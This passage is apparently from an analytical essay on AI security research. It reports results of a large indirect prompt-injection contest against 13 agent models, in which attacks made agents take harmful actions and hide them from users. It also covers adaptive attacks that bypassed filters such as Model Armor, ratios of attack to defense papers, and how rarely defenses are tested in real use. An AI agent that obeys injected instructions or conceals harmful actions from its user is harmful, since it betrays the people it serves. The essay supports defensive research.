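*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and, in most cases, also hid this from the user. Some attacks succeeded against every model, but the success rate ranged from 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

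A rate of 0.5% is a real improvement, and the attackers had advantages they would rarely have in practice, such as seeing the whole conversation beforehand. But a criminal can send the same message to many people. If the rate were the same in an attack on 10,000 users, about 50 would be harmed. The rate also depends on who the attackers are, since a few skilled people carried out a large share of the successful attacks.

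Defenses in ordinary computing have a better record, though attackers have also defeated the Rowhammer protections in memory chips and a cheap countermeasure against power measurements. Memory-safety defenses such as Apple's have held up well enough under years of deliberate attack to make break-ins harder and more expensive. So the premise that working defenses already exist is much stronger for memory-safety bugs than for attacks on AI models.

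### Counting papers

Another question is whether researchers do enough work on defenses. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security research and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The imbalance was larger at security conferences and journals (2.10 to 1) than at AI ones (1.12 to 1). Some leading AI conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, had more defense papers than attack papers.

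The overall ratio of attack papers to defense papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. The 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defense papers, or 1.40 to 1, counting a paper once for each review that cites it. One review of attacks cites 172 attack papers and only 5 defense papers, and leaving it out reduces the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out a review of defenses with guarantees instead, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers, raises the ratio to 1.92.

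Citations can't measure the field's total output either, as Zhang acknowledges. Reviews cite papers that suit their topics, and recent work has had less time to appear in them. Labeling the papers also takes judgment. Zhang counted tools that help people avoid facial recognition as attacks, although someone trying to avoid surveillance would call them defenses.

Paper counts are an even worse measure of protection. Each of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke counts as one defense paper, the same as a defense that protects a billion phones. A field could therefore improve its ratio of defense to attack papers by publishing more defenses that don't work. By Zhang's definitions, the study that broke the 13 defenses would probably count as an attack paper, even though it showed companies which defenses not to rely on.

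Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is more convincing than the count. Attacks are easier to publish because an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, while a defense has to work across many models and attackers without making the system much worse. A defense may also interfere with other defenses, for example by making a model more robust but less private.

### The objection and Zhang's reply

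Zhang considers the objection that the field doesn't need more defense papers because the difficulty is turning existing defenses into protection. Several of the reviews support it. For instance, if hiding a chip's power use requires new hardware, another paper would do little to help.

Zhang accepts that this may be right in some areas but argues that translation alone isn't enough. If companies solve these problems privately, others can't examine the solutions or build on them, and the field doesn't learn what works. Zhang concludes that the bottleneck is partly translation, and that this is a further reason to reward public work on defenses, including engineering and maintenance.

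The reply is reasonable, but it answers a slightly different question. A secret defense can protect a company's customers without adding to public knowledge. Shared knowledge matters most to everyone else, such as smaller companies that can't afford their own security researchers.

The adaptive tests are a stronger reply because they show that many of the defenses waiting for translation would not have worked. But they don't support simply publishing more defenses. Developers had published all 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, but no one without a stake in the result had tested them hard. Such tests can help translation as well as invention, since a company with limited time needs to know which defenses are worth the engineering work.

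### How rarely researchers document real use

A defense can also fail in ways that appear only in daily use, such as producing more alarms than staff can check. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* reviews 289 publications on defenses built with generative adversarial networks and sorts the publications by the most realistic test each one reports.

| Level | What the publication had to show | Publications |
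|---|---|---|
| E1 | An offline test on one dataset | 131 |
| E2 | An offline test with at least two extra safeguards, such as repeated runs and strong alternatives for comparison | 15 |
| E3 | A test on something absent from training, such as later data, another network or new attacks | 108 |
| E4 | A realistic testbed, or measured costs on suitable hardware or across several organizations | 35 |
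| E5 | Sustained use in a real or pilot operation, with new data arriving continuously | 0 |

Replaying recorded traffic doesn't qualify for the top level, and neither does running quickly in a laboratory. The levels describe only how realistic a test was, so a careful E1 study can be more trustworthy than a careless E4 one.

The zero is still striking, but it may have several causes other than failure. About 60% of the publications had appeared since the start of 2024, which leaves little time for a defense to reach regular use. The reviewers also couldn't obtain 410 of the 718 reports they wanted to read, mostly because of paywalls and other access problems. And they included only peer-reviewed publications, which companies have little reason to write.

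Other findings suggest that many of these defenses weren't ready for use. Only 7.4% of the 231 publications with original experiments came with public code or other materials. About two-thirds of all 289 publications addressed no specific threat, so even if a defense were easy to install, a company couldn't tell which attackers it was supposed to stop.

### Defenses that companies don't publish

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defenses, since details can help attackers and a defense that works may be an advantage over competitors. An academic who breaks a product, by contrast, wants to publicize the attack. The public record can therefore contain many attacks and few defenses even if companies protect their systems well.

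Some companies describe their defenses in general terms. Google says it uses several layers of defense to protect Workspace, its office software, from prompt injection. It also says it has specialists attack the system to find weaknesses. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that extra training had made Gemini much better at ignoring injected instructions, but warned that no model is completely immune.

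Outsiders can sometimes test a secret defense without knowing how it works. One of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues bypassed was Model Armor, a filter whose design Google doesn't publish, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. So a secret defense may be weak even if it is already on sale.

Kurakin and colleagues also ran a small test with Google's outside protections switched on. Their attacker succeeded on 6 of 80 tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with up to 25 attempts at each. Resistance was far higher than the 1% in the main experiment, but the attacker was weaker and had fewer attempts, and the tasks were different, so the two results can't show how much these hidden protections helped.

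Secrecy also affects research on attacks. Kurakin and colleagues note that most researchers don't release their adaptive attack tools, because criminals could use them. Dziemian and colleagues gave their complete data only to government institutes in Britain and the United States, while each AI company received the attacks on its own models. This is sensible, but it means other researchers often can't repeat a test when a new model comes out.

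Competitions can get around some of this secrecy, because a company can let strangers attack its product without revealing how the defenses work. Gray Swan has repeated its prompt-injection contest several times in 2026. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan is also running a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as customers use them. This tests the model together with any hidden protections around it.

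The lack of a paper reporting a defense in use is stronger evidence that the defense is missing if outsiders could have found it. Researchers can inspect the software on a phone or computer, as Houy and Bartel did for control-flow integrity, so a defense they don't find there is probably missing. They can't inspect the filters on an AI company's servers in the same way, so the lack of a paper about a filter is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.
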